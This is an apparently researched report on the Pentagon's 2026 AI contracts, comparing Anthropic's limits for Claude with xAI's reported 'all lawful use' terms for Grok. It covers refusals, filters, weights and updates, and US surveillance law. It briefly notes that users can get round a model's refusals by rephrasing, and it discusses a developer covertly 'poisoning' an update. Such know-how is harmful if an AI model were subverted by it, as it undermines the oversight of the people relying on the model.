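The Pentagon's May announcement may have combined new agreements with earlier ones, since it listed OpenAI, which had already signed a contract for classified networks in February. SpaceX's entry could therefore refer to xAI's February deal under its new owner's name, but it could equally refer to a new contract.

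Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* says the language of Google's deal is similar to that of the agreements with OpenAI, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia. This is weak evidence about xAI's terms, because the article dates the OpenAI and xAI deals to March, when both were signed in February, and OpenAI's published clauses differ from Google's in several ways. In October, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) still said only that the deals with Anthropic's competitors "appear to" give the Pentagon more control.

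The way the Pentagon buys a model also affects which terms are likely. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explains that a supplier's rights depend on the purchasing route. An agency that buys AI as an ordinary commercial product generally does so on commercial terms. But the Pentagon's July 2025 award to Anthropic was an "other transaction", which Tillipman describes as a deal outside the main rulebook for federal contracts, in which the two sides negotiate the limits.

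OpenAI's contract for classified networks was an amendment to its own July 2025 agreement, according to the papers released to The Intercept. If xAI's contract was also an amendment, there may be no default clauses from which outsiders could infer its terms, and xAI would have only the limits it negotiated.

### Civilian agencies and the October guidance

In March, Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) suggested that the Pentagon's contract requirements could become de facto rules beyond the military. The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the federal government, had already drafted a clause that would have extended them that way. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government an irrevocable license to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract.

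The civilian draft addressed refusals more explicitly than any language the Pentagon or its suppliers have published. It prohibited an AI system from refusing to produce an output because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". But it would not have required the supplier to retrain the model, so it is unclear what would have happened when a refusal came from the training itself. The draft also let an agency and a supplier negotiate changes to the license in an individual order.

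In June, GSA scaled back the government's license in a revised draft. The law firm PilieroMazza reported that the revision limited the license to the purposes and scope of work in each contract, and called this "a significant narrowing of government rights". Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) also describes GSA as pulling back from the "sweeping" license in the earlier draft.

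The final clause took effect on October 19. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, lists its changes from the June draft, which don't include a return to "any lawful Government purpose". A supplier to a civilian agency can therefore apparently still expect the agency to keep to the work it contracted for. However, the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that the clause takes precedence over any conflicting supplier policy or terms of service.

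The Pentagon issued its own guidance for AI purchases on October 20, with templates that staff can use to request documents from suppliers and write contracts (Harper 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The templates implement President Trump's order against "woke AI", which requires language models to be truthful and politically neutral. Harper does not mention lawful use. The guidance concerns the other demand in the same paragraph of Hegseth's memo, for models without ideological tuning, and does not appear to change what a supplier such as xAI can forbid.

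## Which limits did Anthropic keep for Claude, and how do they differ from Grok's terms?

When its talks with the Pentagon ended, Anthropic was insisting on two limits, a ban on mass surveillance of Americans and a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It was willing to let the military use Claude for almost anything else, and US forces were already using it on classified networks. If the reports about xAI's contract are right, it places neither limit on Grok.

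### What the military could already do with Claude

Anthropic's public usage policy, which ordinary customers agree to, is much stricter than the terms it gave the Pentagon. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, a third-party analysis of the policy, lists weapons development and surveillance among the prohibited uses. In September 2025, Anthropic added a section banning malicious attacks on computers, networks and infrastructure (Anthropic, 2025).

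Anthropic's surveillance rules had fewer exceptions than its competitors' rules, according to a report summarized by Gizmodo. OpenAI's policy, for example, restricted "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which may leave customers with legal authority free to monitor people.

Anthropic can make exceptions to its policy for governments, fitting the restrictions to an agency's "public mission and legal authorities" if it judges that the remaining restrictions and safeguards are adequate. ConductAtlas points out that Anthropic has no mechanism for disclosing these exceptions, so outsiders can't tell from the public policy what a particular agency may do.

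Anthropic has described an early set of exceptions that let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorized analysis of foreign intelligence. Its examples included combating human trafficking and identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns. By January 2026, the military's terms went much further, allowing offensive cyber operations and "certain intelligence collection", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The military could therefore use Claude to gather some intelligence as well as to analyze it.

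The Pentagon used these permissions heavily. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes Claude as the department's most widely used frontier model (one of the most advanced). Anthropic also trained the Claude Gov models to handle classified material, which the commercial version may refuse to work with.

The two exclusions caused no trouble for a long time. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), from the Washington lawsuit, states that the department did not object to them when it began using Claude Gov. That is one party's account, but other evidence supports it. The California court treated it as undisputed that a Pentagon security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, while the restrictions were in force.

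### What counts as a fully autonomous weapon?

Neither exclusion appears to have a public contract definition, and descriptions of them differ. In February, Axios reported that Anthropic wanted to block "the development of fully autonomous weapons". The court and Anthropic's lawyers use the phrase "lethal autonomous warfare". In a public statement on February 26, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that today's AI is not reliable enough to "power fully autonomous weapons".

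Suppose an engineer asks Claude to fix a bug in the navigation code of a drone that will use other software to pick its own targets. Under Axios' wording, Anthropic could object, because Claude would be helping to develop the weapon. Under the other two descriptions, Anthropic probably couldn't, because Claude wouldn't be running the drone or choosing its targets.

The narrower reading fits Amodei's explanation better. He objected to relying on current models in combat, but wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", which would be odd if he wanted to stop anyone from developing them. Axios may just have worded this loosely, but a reader who relied on its phrase would think Anthropic had refused more than it probably did.

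The word "lethal" may also narrow the ban. An interceptor that fires at incoming missiles without waiting for human approval is a fully autonomous weapon under the usual definition. But a ban on lethal autonomous warfare might not cover it, because the missiles it destroys carry no people.

The Pentagon raised almost exactly this case. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reported that in early December 2025 Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, asked Amodei what would happen if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Anthropic's models could stop them. Amodei's answer outraged Michael.

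Michael later described what seems to be the same conversation to the court under oath. He said that at a December 4 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of Anthropic's limits. Anthropic denies ever asking for a role in approving the department's operational decisions. The California court found no evidence that the company had sought any restriction on those decisions beyond the usage policy.

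The two accounts can be reconciled if the exclusion covered missile defense. The Pentagon would then have needed an exception to use Claude for it, and only Anthropic could have granted one. Anthropic could have thought it was helping by offering to do that quickly, while Michael could have taken the offer to mean that a general would have to phone a software company during an attack. A clause that plainly permitted missile defense would have removed the problem. Amodei seems to have tried something similar, because Michael wrote to him that the Pentagon made "no distinction" between defensive and offensive weapons, according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026).

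Every version of the exclusion allows weapons that a person controls. Amodei called partially autonomous weapons, like those in use in Ukraine, "vital to the defense of democracy". If Claude drew up a list of targets and an officer decided whether to strike each one, Anthropic's limit would not apply. It is less clear whether it would apply if the officer approved a hundred targets in ten minutes, because none of the public descriptions specifies how much thought a human decision requires.

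### What counts as mass surveillance?

The surveillance exclusion has similar problems. Anthropic's statement refers to "mass domestic surveillance", while the court refers to "mass surveillance of Americans". The first phrase might cover a French student in Ohio but not an American living in Paris, and the second might cover the American but not the student.

The Next Web makes Anthropic's exclusion sound broader than it was by leaving out the word "mass" and describing the limit as one on "domestic surveillance". That wording would stop the military from using Claude in a lawful investigation of one suspected spy, but Amodei's statement supports lawful counterintelligence (catching foreign spies).

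Nobody has published how many people or how much data it takes for surveillance to count as "mass". Fortune (2026) suggested that the whole dispute could depend on how each side defined "autonomous" and "surveillance" in practice. The Pentagon had said publicly that it didn't intend to conduct mass surveillance or remove humans from targeting decisions. If it meant this, Anthropic was asking it to rule out things it didn't plan to do. The Pentagon could still have had a reason to refuse, since a broad definition of either term might have covered things it did plan to do.

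### Why Anthropic kept these two limits

In the statement Anthropic published on February 26, Amodei wrote that in a few cases AI can "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values", and that some uses are beyond what current technology can do safely. The exclusion of surveillance rests mainly on the first reason, and the exclusion of autonomous weapons mainly on the second.

The argument for the limit on weapons is that models make mistakes, and in a fully autonomous weapon nobody is there to catch a mistake before it kills someone. The California court listed among the undisputed facts that language models can make mistaken judgments and that the danger grows when they act with little or no human supervision.

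There is less evidence about Claude in particular, because Anthropic says it has never tested Claude for either excluded use. That is a good reason for Anthropic not to vouch for Claude in those uses, but it also means Anthropic cannot cite a test that Claude failed. The Pentagon runs its own evaluations before it approves a new Claude model for operations, and it could fairly have replied that it knows more than Anthropic does about whether something is ready for combat.

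This objection would also no longer apply if models became reliable enough, but better models would make the surveillance problem worse. Suppose an agency lawfully buys the location records of a million phones. A team of analysts could follow only a few of those people closely, but a model could write a profile of every one. Anthropic argues that existing law doesn't account for this. Pirate Wires reported that Amodei told CBS News the law has not "caught up", and on that view the remedy is new law.

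Amodei also had a more practical worry, which Anthropic raised in the talks, that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". OpenAI's March amendment would do little to prevent this because it covers only surveillance that the Pentagon conducts "intentionally".

Michael answered that the government should have the final say over how it uses the technology, a person familiar with the talks told The Philadelphia Inquirer. Amodei told CBS, in an interview quoted by Pirate Wires, that for now Anthropic is the one seeing the technology "on the front line". That is a decent reply on reliability, since Anthropic knows its own models well, but a weaker one on surveillance. Engineers can explain what a model can do with a million phone records, but that doesn't give them special authority on whether the government should be allowed to do it.

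Anthropic also told the court that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", an objection that better technology would not have removed.

### The last offers before the deadline

The dispute began in September 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. Anthropic says the Pentagon first insisted on "all lawful uses" during those talks. The demand also covered the Pentagon's contractors and subcontractors. After Anthropic's concessions, only the two exclusions remained in dispute.

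Amodei and Michael traded draft contract language by email from early December to early March. In January, after weeks of silence, Michael wrote that he was "hoping that we are closer to engaging with your revised POV", and Amodei repeated his limits. Michael called them "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles", according to The Next Web. Amodei defended the limits at greatest length in a January 15 email, where he presented them as advice from people who knew how the models fail. He wrote that Anthropic was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations.

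Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, the day after Axios reported the xAI deal. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised them. The government did not dispute her account. If Hegseth was right and was counting xAI among those vendors, xAI signed without asking for either exclusion. But he had a reason to exaggerate, because he was trying to make Anthropic feel replaceable.

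The Pentagon sent new contract language the night before Amodei's public refusal. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that the language was "framed as compromise" but came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Amodei said that an offer the Pentagon made at some point in the talks had appeared to meet Anthropic's terms, but included phrases such as "if the Pentagon deems it appropriate" and "to do anything in line with laws".

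A contract that forbids mass surveillance except where the Pentagon deems it appropriate still lets the Pentagon decide when to allow it. "In line with laws" has much the same effect as the qualifiers in OpenAI's contract, so Anthropic may have turned down terms close to those OpenAI signed on February 27. But this description of the Pentagon's draft comes from Amodei, who was explaining why he had rejected it.

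The two sides may also have disagreed about a specific practice, as well as about who should have the final say. According to a summary on the news site Coinlive, Amodei wrote in an internal memo that the Pentagon proposed removing a clause on "bulk acquisition and analysis of data" near the end of the talks. The clause would have covered something like the million phone records. The summary is secondhand, but the memo seems to be genuine, since Anthropic published an apology from Amodei in March for a leaked internal post he wrote within hours of Trump's order.

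In its last offer, Anthropic proposed to keep working for the military with the two exclusions in place. If the Pentagon preferred another supplier, Anthropic promised to help with the transition and to keep its models available in the meantime on the "expansive terms" it had proposed.

Michael remembers the talks differently. He told Pirate Wires that Anthropic "just couldn't get there". He also found it suspicious that press leaks centered on two frightening topics when the sides had discussed many others. The Next Web noted that financial disclosures show he held stock in xAI, so his account needs some caution. This doesn't prove that the stock influenced him, but he was negotiating with one of xAI's main competitors.

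Talks continued after the deadline. On March 4, after the Pentagon's lawyers had reviewed another draft from Amodei, Michael wrote to him, "I think we are very close here". Anthropic received the formal supply-chain risk finding later that day. Negotiators often claim to be close to a deal, so the email is only modest evidence that the gap had narrowed. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the two exclusions were unacceptable in any form.

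### xAI's public usage policy

xAI's public policy does not mention autonomous weapons or mass surveillance by name. xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), which took effect in January 2025, forbids espionage, spying and hacking. It also forbids customers to use Grok to critically harm human life, destroy property or develop weapons of mass destruction. The current version, SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), dates from August 2026. It keeps nearly all of these bans and adds one on high-stakes automated decisions that affect a person's safety or rights. Since the bans appear in versions from before and after the February agreement, the policy in force at the time probably contained them too.

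Taken literally, this policy would make Grok nearly useless to an army, since air strikes kill people and destroy property. The ban on espionage comes under a heading about complying with the law, so xAI could read it as covering only illegal espionage. But the bans on harming people and destroying property also appear under a heading of their own, without that qualification.

Yet the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, stated under oath that Grok had helped US forces strike 2,000 targets in Iran. It is far more likely that xAI's public policy doesn't apply to that work than that the Pentagon broke it on such an enormous scale. The policy doesn't mention government customers, so any exception for the military would have to be in a contract.

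### xAI's terms for federal buyers

xAI has separate terms for federal agencies that buy through the General Services Administration's purchasing system. xAI's *Enterprise Customer Agreement*, in a version from June 2025, requires the agency to follow the usage policy, which xAI attached to the agreement. It includes some rules that would be awkward for the military. Customers may not present Grok's output as the work of a human, so the Army press officer who sent out a model's retirement greeting under a general's name would be in breach. They also may not use tools to probe or benchmark the service, which would make it hard to test Grok before relying on it.

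These terms give an agency more protection than an ordinary business gets. xAI may make only minor changes to the attached policy. During a formal dispute, it must keep providing the service and comply with the government contracting officer's decisions. It may still suspend access temporarily if it suspects misuse or illegal activity, and it isn't obvious how that right fits with the duty to keep providing the service.

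SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), which date from October, put business customers in a weaker position. The company can update its usage policy, monitor customers for compliance and block particular prompts or answers without warning. It can also end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice.

Nothing public shows that any of these documents governs Grok on classified networks, and there is good reason to doubt that they do. The federal terms describe an "online software-as-a-service" product, which is a poor match for networks with no connection to the public internet. Hegseth's January memo was also meant to remove usage policies like these. xAI could still have kept a few of its rules in the classified agreement, such as the ban on developing weapons of mass destruction, but there is no evidence that it did.

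### How much do the two sets of terms differ?

Both companies' terms allow most military uses of AI. The Pentagon could use either model to summarize foreign intelligence, plan supply deliveries, support a cyberattack or suggest targets for an officer to approve, as long as the work was lawful. Amodei told the Pentagon that he knew of no case in which Anthropic's restrictions had obstructed a military operation. Michael told the court that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one operation. But Michael identified no attempt to stop it, and Amodei had assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

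Anthropic's contract excludes two uses that xAI's does not. The Pentagon would break its contract with Anthropic if it used Claude for lawful mass surveillance of Americans, but xAI would apparently have no grounds to object if Grok were used the same way.

The table compares the terms Anthropic was offering in February with what is known about Grok on classified networks. "Documented" entries are based on a published document or a named official, "reported" entries are based on what unnamed people told journalists, and "inferred" entries are based on other evidence, such as competitors' contracts.

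| Subject | Claude | Grok on classified networks |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans, but lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence are acceptable | Reported: any lawful surveillance |
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons, but partially autonomous ones are acceptable | Reported: any lawful use, with no known exception for autonomous weapons |
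| Other weapons work | Acceptable if lawful, since Anthropic was keeping only the two exclusions | Documented: US forces used Grok in strikes on Iran. Inferred: other lawful weapons work is acceptable too |
| Intelligence analysis | Acceptable for foreign intelligence, along with some collection | Inferred: acceptable if lawful, because "all lawful use" has no exception for it |
| Who interprets the terms | Anthropic could dispute the Pentagon's reading of the two exclusions, but could not see how the Pentagon used Claude | Inferred: the Pentagon, at least at first, because the main question is whether a use is lawful |
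| Who may change the terms | Anthropic could grant exceptions, and the two sides negotiated other changes | Inferred: both sides would have to agree. The federal terms that let xAI make minor policy changes probably don't apply |

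## What control does the developer keep after agreeing?

A developer that accepts "all lawful use" gives up its right to object to lawful uses, but it still trains the model. Training is probably xAI's main influence over what Grok does on classified networks. Other controls, such as monitoring for misuse or cutting off access, work badly on a network the developer can't reach. No public information shows which of these other controls xAI kept.

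The standard gives the Pentagon permission to use a model, not a promise that the model will do what a user asks. Similarly, a rental company that lets a customer use a van for any lawful purpose hasn't agreed to remove the device that keeps it under 60 miles an hour, even where driving at 65 is legal.

### Training and refusals

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on examples of requests it should decline, or by rewarding it when it declines them. This training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Every copy of the model therefore has these refusals, and they work just as well without an internet connection.

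A model's refusals are not very precise. The model reacts mostly to the wording of a request, so a user can sometimes get around a refusal by rephrasing. It also can't check who is asking or what orders they have. The Intercept reported that the consumer version of ChatGPT declines to help prioritize targets for drone strikes. That refusal is sensible for the general public, but it would make the model useless to an officer whose job is planning those strikes.

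A military supplier has good reason to train a version of its model that refuses less. OpenAI says it is not giving the Pentagon "guardrails off" models or models without safety training. It says other developers, which it doesn't name, have reduced their safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. OpenAI made this comparison while defending an unpopular deal, and it didn't explain how its military models differ from its commercial ones.

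### The government version of Grok

On December 22, 2025, the Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI* announced an agreement to put Grok on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. xAI said the systems it would supply were "specially designed" for military and national security users and suitable for "critical mission use cases" as well as office work.

"Specially designed" could mean that xAI trained Grok to refuse less, trained it on military vocabulary, or just put the commercial model on more secure servers. Vincent calls the Pentagon's new models "military-tuned" but doesn't describe the tuning.

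When Grok reached GenAI.mil on August 31, the Department of War's announcement listed its features, including a choice of faster or more thorough reasoning and reusable "playbooks" that record how an office does a task. The example uses were supply chain management and market research for purchasing staff. The announcement doesn't mention refusals, filters or limits on use. The 1.7 million GenAI.mil users it cites had joined before Grok was available there.

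The platform also limits what a model can do, whatever the developer has agreed to. One official told Vincent that GenAI.mil couldn't work inside the official's email and didn't let other software call its models. The official could do four hours of government work in 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude account.

The version of Grok on GenAI.mil may behave differently from the one on classified networks, because it is for unclassified work and the Pentagon's suppliers and deployment methods vary between systems. The Pentagon said in a sworn statement that a "Grok Gov Model" helped with strikes on Iran, which suggests that at least one version accepts some military requests that a consumer chatbot would refuse.

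### The "minimal refusal rates" draft

A contract can also specify how often a model may refuse. The Pentagon tried to get a term like this from OpenAI, according to contract documents that The Intercept obtained through its lawsuit. One version of the contract, labeled "P00003", requires OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defines as models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates".

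The document doesn't indicate which requests the Pentagon had in mind. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards". It might instead mean that the model refuses very few legitimate military requests but still refuses others. Such a model would be hard to build, because whether a request is lawful often depends on facts outside the conversation, such as who a target is or whether a court has approved a search. A model trained to refuse fewer lawful requests would probably refuse fewer unlawful ones too.

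OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that the phrase is in their contract. OpenAI says it has "never agreed" to such language and that the document was probably a draft the department wrote before hearing OpenAI's objections. Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss said, slightly more narrowly, that the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI", which leaves open whether an earlier contract included it.

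A separate document, signed on February 6, provides some evidence against the denials. In it, OpenAI and the government indicated that OpenAI had agreed that day to an expanded version of P00003. If that was the version The Intercept received, OpenAI accepted the phrase. But the two sides may have used the label P00003 for several drafts.

The government has not made clear whether this document is the signed contract. After The Intercept contacted OpenAI, a Justice Department lawyer withdrew an initial confirmation that it was, and later promised the right document without giving a date. Trevor Tiedeman, an assistant to the under secretary for research and engineering, suggested that the document might be a draft but wasn't sure. He promised a full explanation and then stopped replying.

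OpenAI is probably right about the final contract, since lying about a document the government has promised to release would be risky. The final text might settle the matter, because OpenAI's February 27 contract has a section with the same heading about "Mission Models". For now, the government has blacked out everything under that heading.

OpenAI's account confirms that the Pentagon asked for a model that rarely refuses. The Pentagon may well have asked xAI for the same thing, although The Intercept doesn't report finding that wording in xAI's documents.

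### Filters around the model

A filter is a separate program that checks a user's request or the model's answer, then blocks it or flags it for review. Many filters are small AI models called classifiers. A developer can improve or remove a filter quickly because neither requires retraining the main model.

A filter for a classified network has to run inside that network, and its warnings normally stay there, as the risk scores for the military's version of Claude did.

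OpenAI claims to have much more control than Anthropic had. It says it has "full discretion" over its "safety stack", including filters it runs and updates itself, and can therefore "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. OpenAI doesn't explain how this works on a network cut off from the internet. Presumably its cleared staff would have to work inside the network, or the Pentagon would have to send results out. The safety stack doesn't appear in the contract clauses OpenAI has published.

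Even a filter that OpenAI fully controlled would miss some violations. If an analyst asked the model to summarize a thousand phone records, the filter might be unable to detect whether the phones belonged to Americans.

Google's reported terms leave it less control. Under the terms eWeek described, Google could be required to loosen a filter for a use it has no power to stop.

The terms xAI agreed to for filters on classified networks are not public. The company may have lifted its ordinary safeguards there, as Axios reported it did for unclassified systems, because they would interfere with classified work more often.

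### Where the model runs and who holds the weights

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help. They can also retrain it to refuse less, although a contract may forbid this. A developer can switch off a model running on its own computers, but not a copy running on someone else's.

Once Anthropic hands a model to the Pentagon or a main contractor for use on the Pentagon's systems, it can't "access, alter, or shut down" the model, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company also told the Washington appeals court it had no "kill switch".

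Anthropic had an obvious interest in making this argument, but the government later largely conceded it. On March 17, Emil Michael said in a sworn declaration that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from new versions of the model.

OpenAI says it deploys its models only in the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as a computer inside a drone. It argues that this rules out fully autonomous weapons, which would need the model on board. That is reasonable for a drone that has to keep fighting after an enemy jams its radio, but a model in the cloud could still choose a drone's targets before launch or send it instructions over a working connection.

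Nobody has disclosed who holds the weights of the classified version of Grok. The government cited Grok's military value when it defended xAI's data center near Memphis in court. This doesn't establish that the classified version runs there, because xAI could be using the site to train Grok.

### Updates

A deployed model doesn't change on its own. The California court explained that Anthropic can't update Claude like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace the old one. The Pentagon and the cloud companies that host the model test the replacement before anyone uses it in operations. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behavior with earlier results and with human answers. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests.

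The developer decides how the model's next version behaves, and the Pentagon decides whether to install it. A developer could make a new version refuse more requests, but if testers noticed, the Pentagon could keep the old one. Testers might miss a refusal that only an unusual request triggers.

In the California case, the government's main worry became that Anthropic might deliberately "poison" an update. The court answered that many suppliers of military technology could try to slip unwanted functions into an update, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If so, xAI could in principle poison an update to Grok. The government trusted xAI more, but nothing in the court's account suggests that the government had better technical protection against xAI.

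A developer can also refuse to supply the next version of its model. That could be a strong threat because models improve quickly, but it works much better for a sole supplier. If xAI withheld a new Grok, the Pentagon could move the work to ChatGPT or Gemini. It is not publicly known whether xAI has promised to deliver updates.

### What the developer can see

A developer running an ordinary online service processes every request on its own computers, so it can keep records and look for misuse. But on a classified network, the records are secret and stay with the customer.

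On February 28, the first day of US operations in Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in the city of Minab and killed at least 120 children, according to Amnesty International. Amnesty, Human Rights Watch and several news organizations concluded that it was probably a US-made Tomahawk. At the time, the military was using Claude in Maven Smart System, a platform that suggests and ranks targets. Asked about Claude's part in the strike, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that "we don't know exactly how these models were used" (The Next Web, *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used*, 2026).

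Amodei added that he thought the military had obeyed Anthropic's principle that "a human makes the final decision". The Next Web objected that he couldn't know this without knowing how the military had used Claude. That seems right, because although Amodei may have known that officers normally approve Maven's targets, that isn't evidence about this strike. Anthropic had a limit in its contract but no way to check whether the military had kept to it.

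A developer can always ask how its model is being used, but asking can be held against it. In his March 2 memo justifying the supply-chain risk finding, Michael cited Anthropic's questioning of Claude's use in an operation as something that increased the risk the company posed. Other suppliers, including xAI, now have a reason not to ask such questions.

OpenAI would need to see some prompts, answers or filter results to verify anything independently. It may have negotiated better access in the "System Oversight" section of its contract, but that section is blacked out. The equivalent terms for Grok on classified networks are not public.

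### Staff inside the military

Company staff who work alongside the military may see things their employer can't see from outside. OpenAI's February 27 contract provides for its engineers to help government employees set up and use its models. The Intercept quotes the contract as allowing the engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations.

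An engineer at one of these headquarters might notice a misuse that no filter would catch. But people with security clearances have to keep classified information secret, so the engineer might not be allowed to tell OpenAI's executives. Also, as The Intercept describes the clause, the engineers' job is to help the military use the model, not to inspect how it does so. OpenAI says that safety researchers with clearances will also be "in the loop", but it doesn't say whether they can stop anything.

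Embedded staff can also make a model more useful to the military. If officers complain that it refuses their requests, an engineer on site is well placed to get that fixed. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at the University of Cambridge who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that the contracts showed AI companies were more closely integrated into the Pentagon's AI work than people had understood. She thought this cast "some doubt" on the limits the companies said they had placed on that work.

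xAI advertised engineers with government clearances in July 2025. Whether any of them work with Grok on classified networks, and what they may report to xAI, is not public.

### The right to end the contract

OpenAI says it could end its contract if the government broke the terms. Under a contract that allows "all lawful use" with no other limits, this right would be of little help to a developer appalled by a lawful use, because the government would not have broken the terms. The developer would need a separate right to end the contract for any reason. Even if the government used the model illegally, the developer would have to find out before it could act.

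Ending the agreement might not stop the Pentagon from using the model. If the Pentagon held the weights, it could still have a working copy after losing the legal right to use it. The developer would then have to persuade the Pentagon to comply with the contract or a court to enforce it.

The government may also try to keep a supplier from leaving. On February 24, Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might make it supply Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies' production for national defense. Three days later he chose to exclude the company instead, but declared that it would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic didn't help during that period. Anthropic had already offered to help with the transition, so nobody tested these threats.

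The military has an understandable reason to worry about a developer withdrawing suddenly, and the Washington appeals court was also concerned about models that stop working. The public record doesn't include any exit terms for xAI, such as how much notice it would have to give or whether the Pentagon could keep using Grok afterward.

### A lawful request that the model refuses

Suppose that during a war an Air Force officer asks Grok to rank ten enemy rocket launchers by how urgently to strike them. The launchers are lawful targets, and the officer will decide what to do with the list, but Grok declines.

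If Grok refuses an officer's lawful request for a list, xAI can't object to the use under the terms it reportedly accepted, but the officer still doesn't have the list. The officer could rephrase the request or try another model, which would probably be enough for a single list. If Grok refused such requests every day, the Pentagon would want a permanent fix.

If a filter caused Grok's refusals, whoever ran the filter could loosen it, perhaps within hours. If the refusals came from Grok's training, xAI would have to train a new version, or the Pentagon would need the model's weights and the right to retrain it. The rest of the contract determines whether the Pentagon could demand any of this.

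| Type of term | What the Pentagon could demand | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to use the model, and nothing more | No change, although it could ask for one or switch suppliers | "All lawful use" on its own |
| The developer controls its safeguards | No change to them | OpenAI's description of its contract |
| The developer must adjust safeguards on request | Looser settings and filters, but not clearly retraining | Google's contract, as reported |
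| The model must rarely refuse | A model that meets this standard, which could require retraining | The disputed OpenAI document |

Under a bare "all lawful use" clause, the Pentagon could argue that a trained refusal is just the developer's usage policy in another form. Hegseth's January memo supports this argument, since he wanted models free of suppliers' limits on lawful uses. xAI could reply that permission to use Grok doesn't oblige the company to change the model. xAI would have the better argument if its clause resembles the one OpenAI published, which provides only that the Pentagon "may use" the system.

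xAI might not want to have that argument with such a large customer. It could retrain Grok simply to keep the Pentagon's business. If it did refuse, the outcome would depend on whether its contract also has a term like Google's or a limit on refusals, and on whether the Pentagon may retrain Grok without xAI's consent.

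## What surveillance of Americans does the law allow the military?

"All lawful use" rules out some mass surveillance of Americans, but probably not all. The military can't lawfully record every phone call in Ohio, but it may be able to buy the location records of a million Americans' phones and have a model work out where the owners go, because no court has directly decided whether that requires a warrant. None of the main surveillance rules defines "mass surveillance", so the Pentagon can't use them to look up whether a project counts.

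The rules on military surveillance of Americans come from the Constitution, Congress, the president and the Pentagon. They mostly restrict how agencies get information about Americans, with fewer limits on how they use information they already hold, which is where a language model makes the most difference.

### When the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant

The Fourth Amendment bans "unreasonable searches and seizures" and binds the military as well as the police. Investigators generally need a warrant from a judge to search for evidence of a crime. The judge must find good reason to expect evidence and must limit what the investigators may search.

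For decades the Fourth Amendment did little to protect records that a company held. In the 1970s the Supreme Court let investigators get bank records and lists of dialed phone numbers without a warrant, on the theory that customers had voluntarily given the information to a business. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made an exception for phone location records. Police investigating a string of robberies had ordered a wireless carrier to hand over seven days of a suspect's records without a warrant. The Court held that this was a search, because people carry their phones almost everywhere, so the records show almost everywhere they go, and nobody really chooses to share that with the phone company.

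On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court extended the exception to much shorter periods in *Chatrie v. United States*. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia, police got a warrant for Google's data on phones within 150 meters of it. Google gave them anonymous data on 19 users, then more data on nine of those, and finally three names. The government argued that obtaining only two hours of location data was not a search, but the Court disagreed. It observed that such data lets officers look back at any place they choose, and included a protest march among its examples.

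Neither case involved the military or a purchase. In both, the police used a legal order to make a company hand over its records.

### Can the military buy what it would need a warrant to demand?

Commercially available information includes detailed location records. Resch's *Surveillance for Sale* describes two ways brokers get them. Some pay app developers to include code that reports the phone's location. Others join the automated auctions that decide which ad a phone displays. These auctions can send the phone's coordinates to many possible advertisers, and even the losing bidders can collect the data. Someone who opens a weather app may therefore have their location recorded in a database that a government agency buys.

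The Defense Intelligence Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, has used data like this. It told Senator Ron Wyden in a memo that its analysts had searched a commercial database for Americans' movements in five investigations over two and a half years. They had no warrants, according to a New York Times report that appears on Stare Into The Lights My Pretties as *Intelligence Analysts Use US Smartphone Location Data Without Warrants, Memo Says*.

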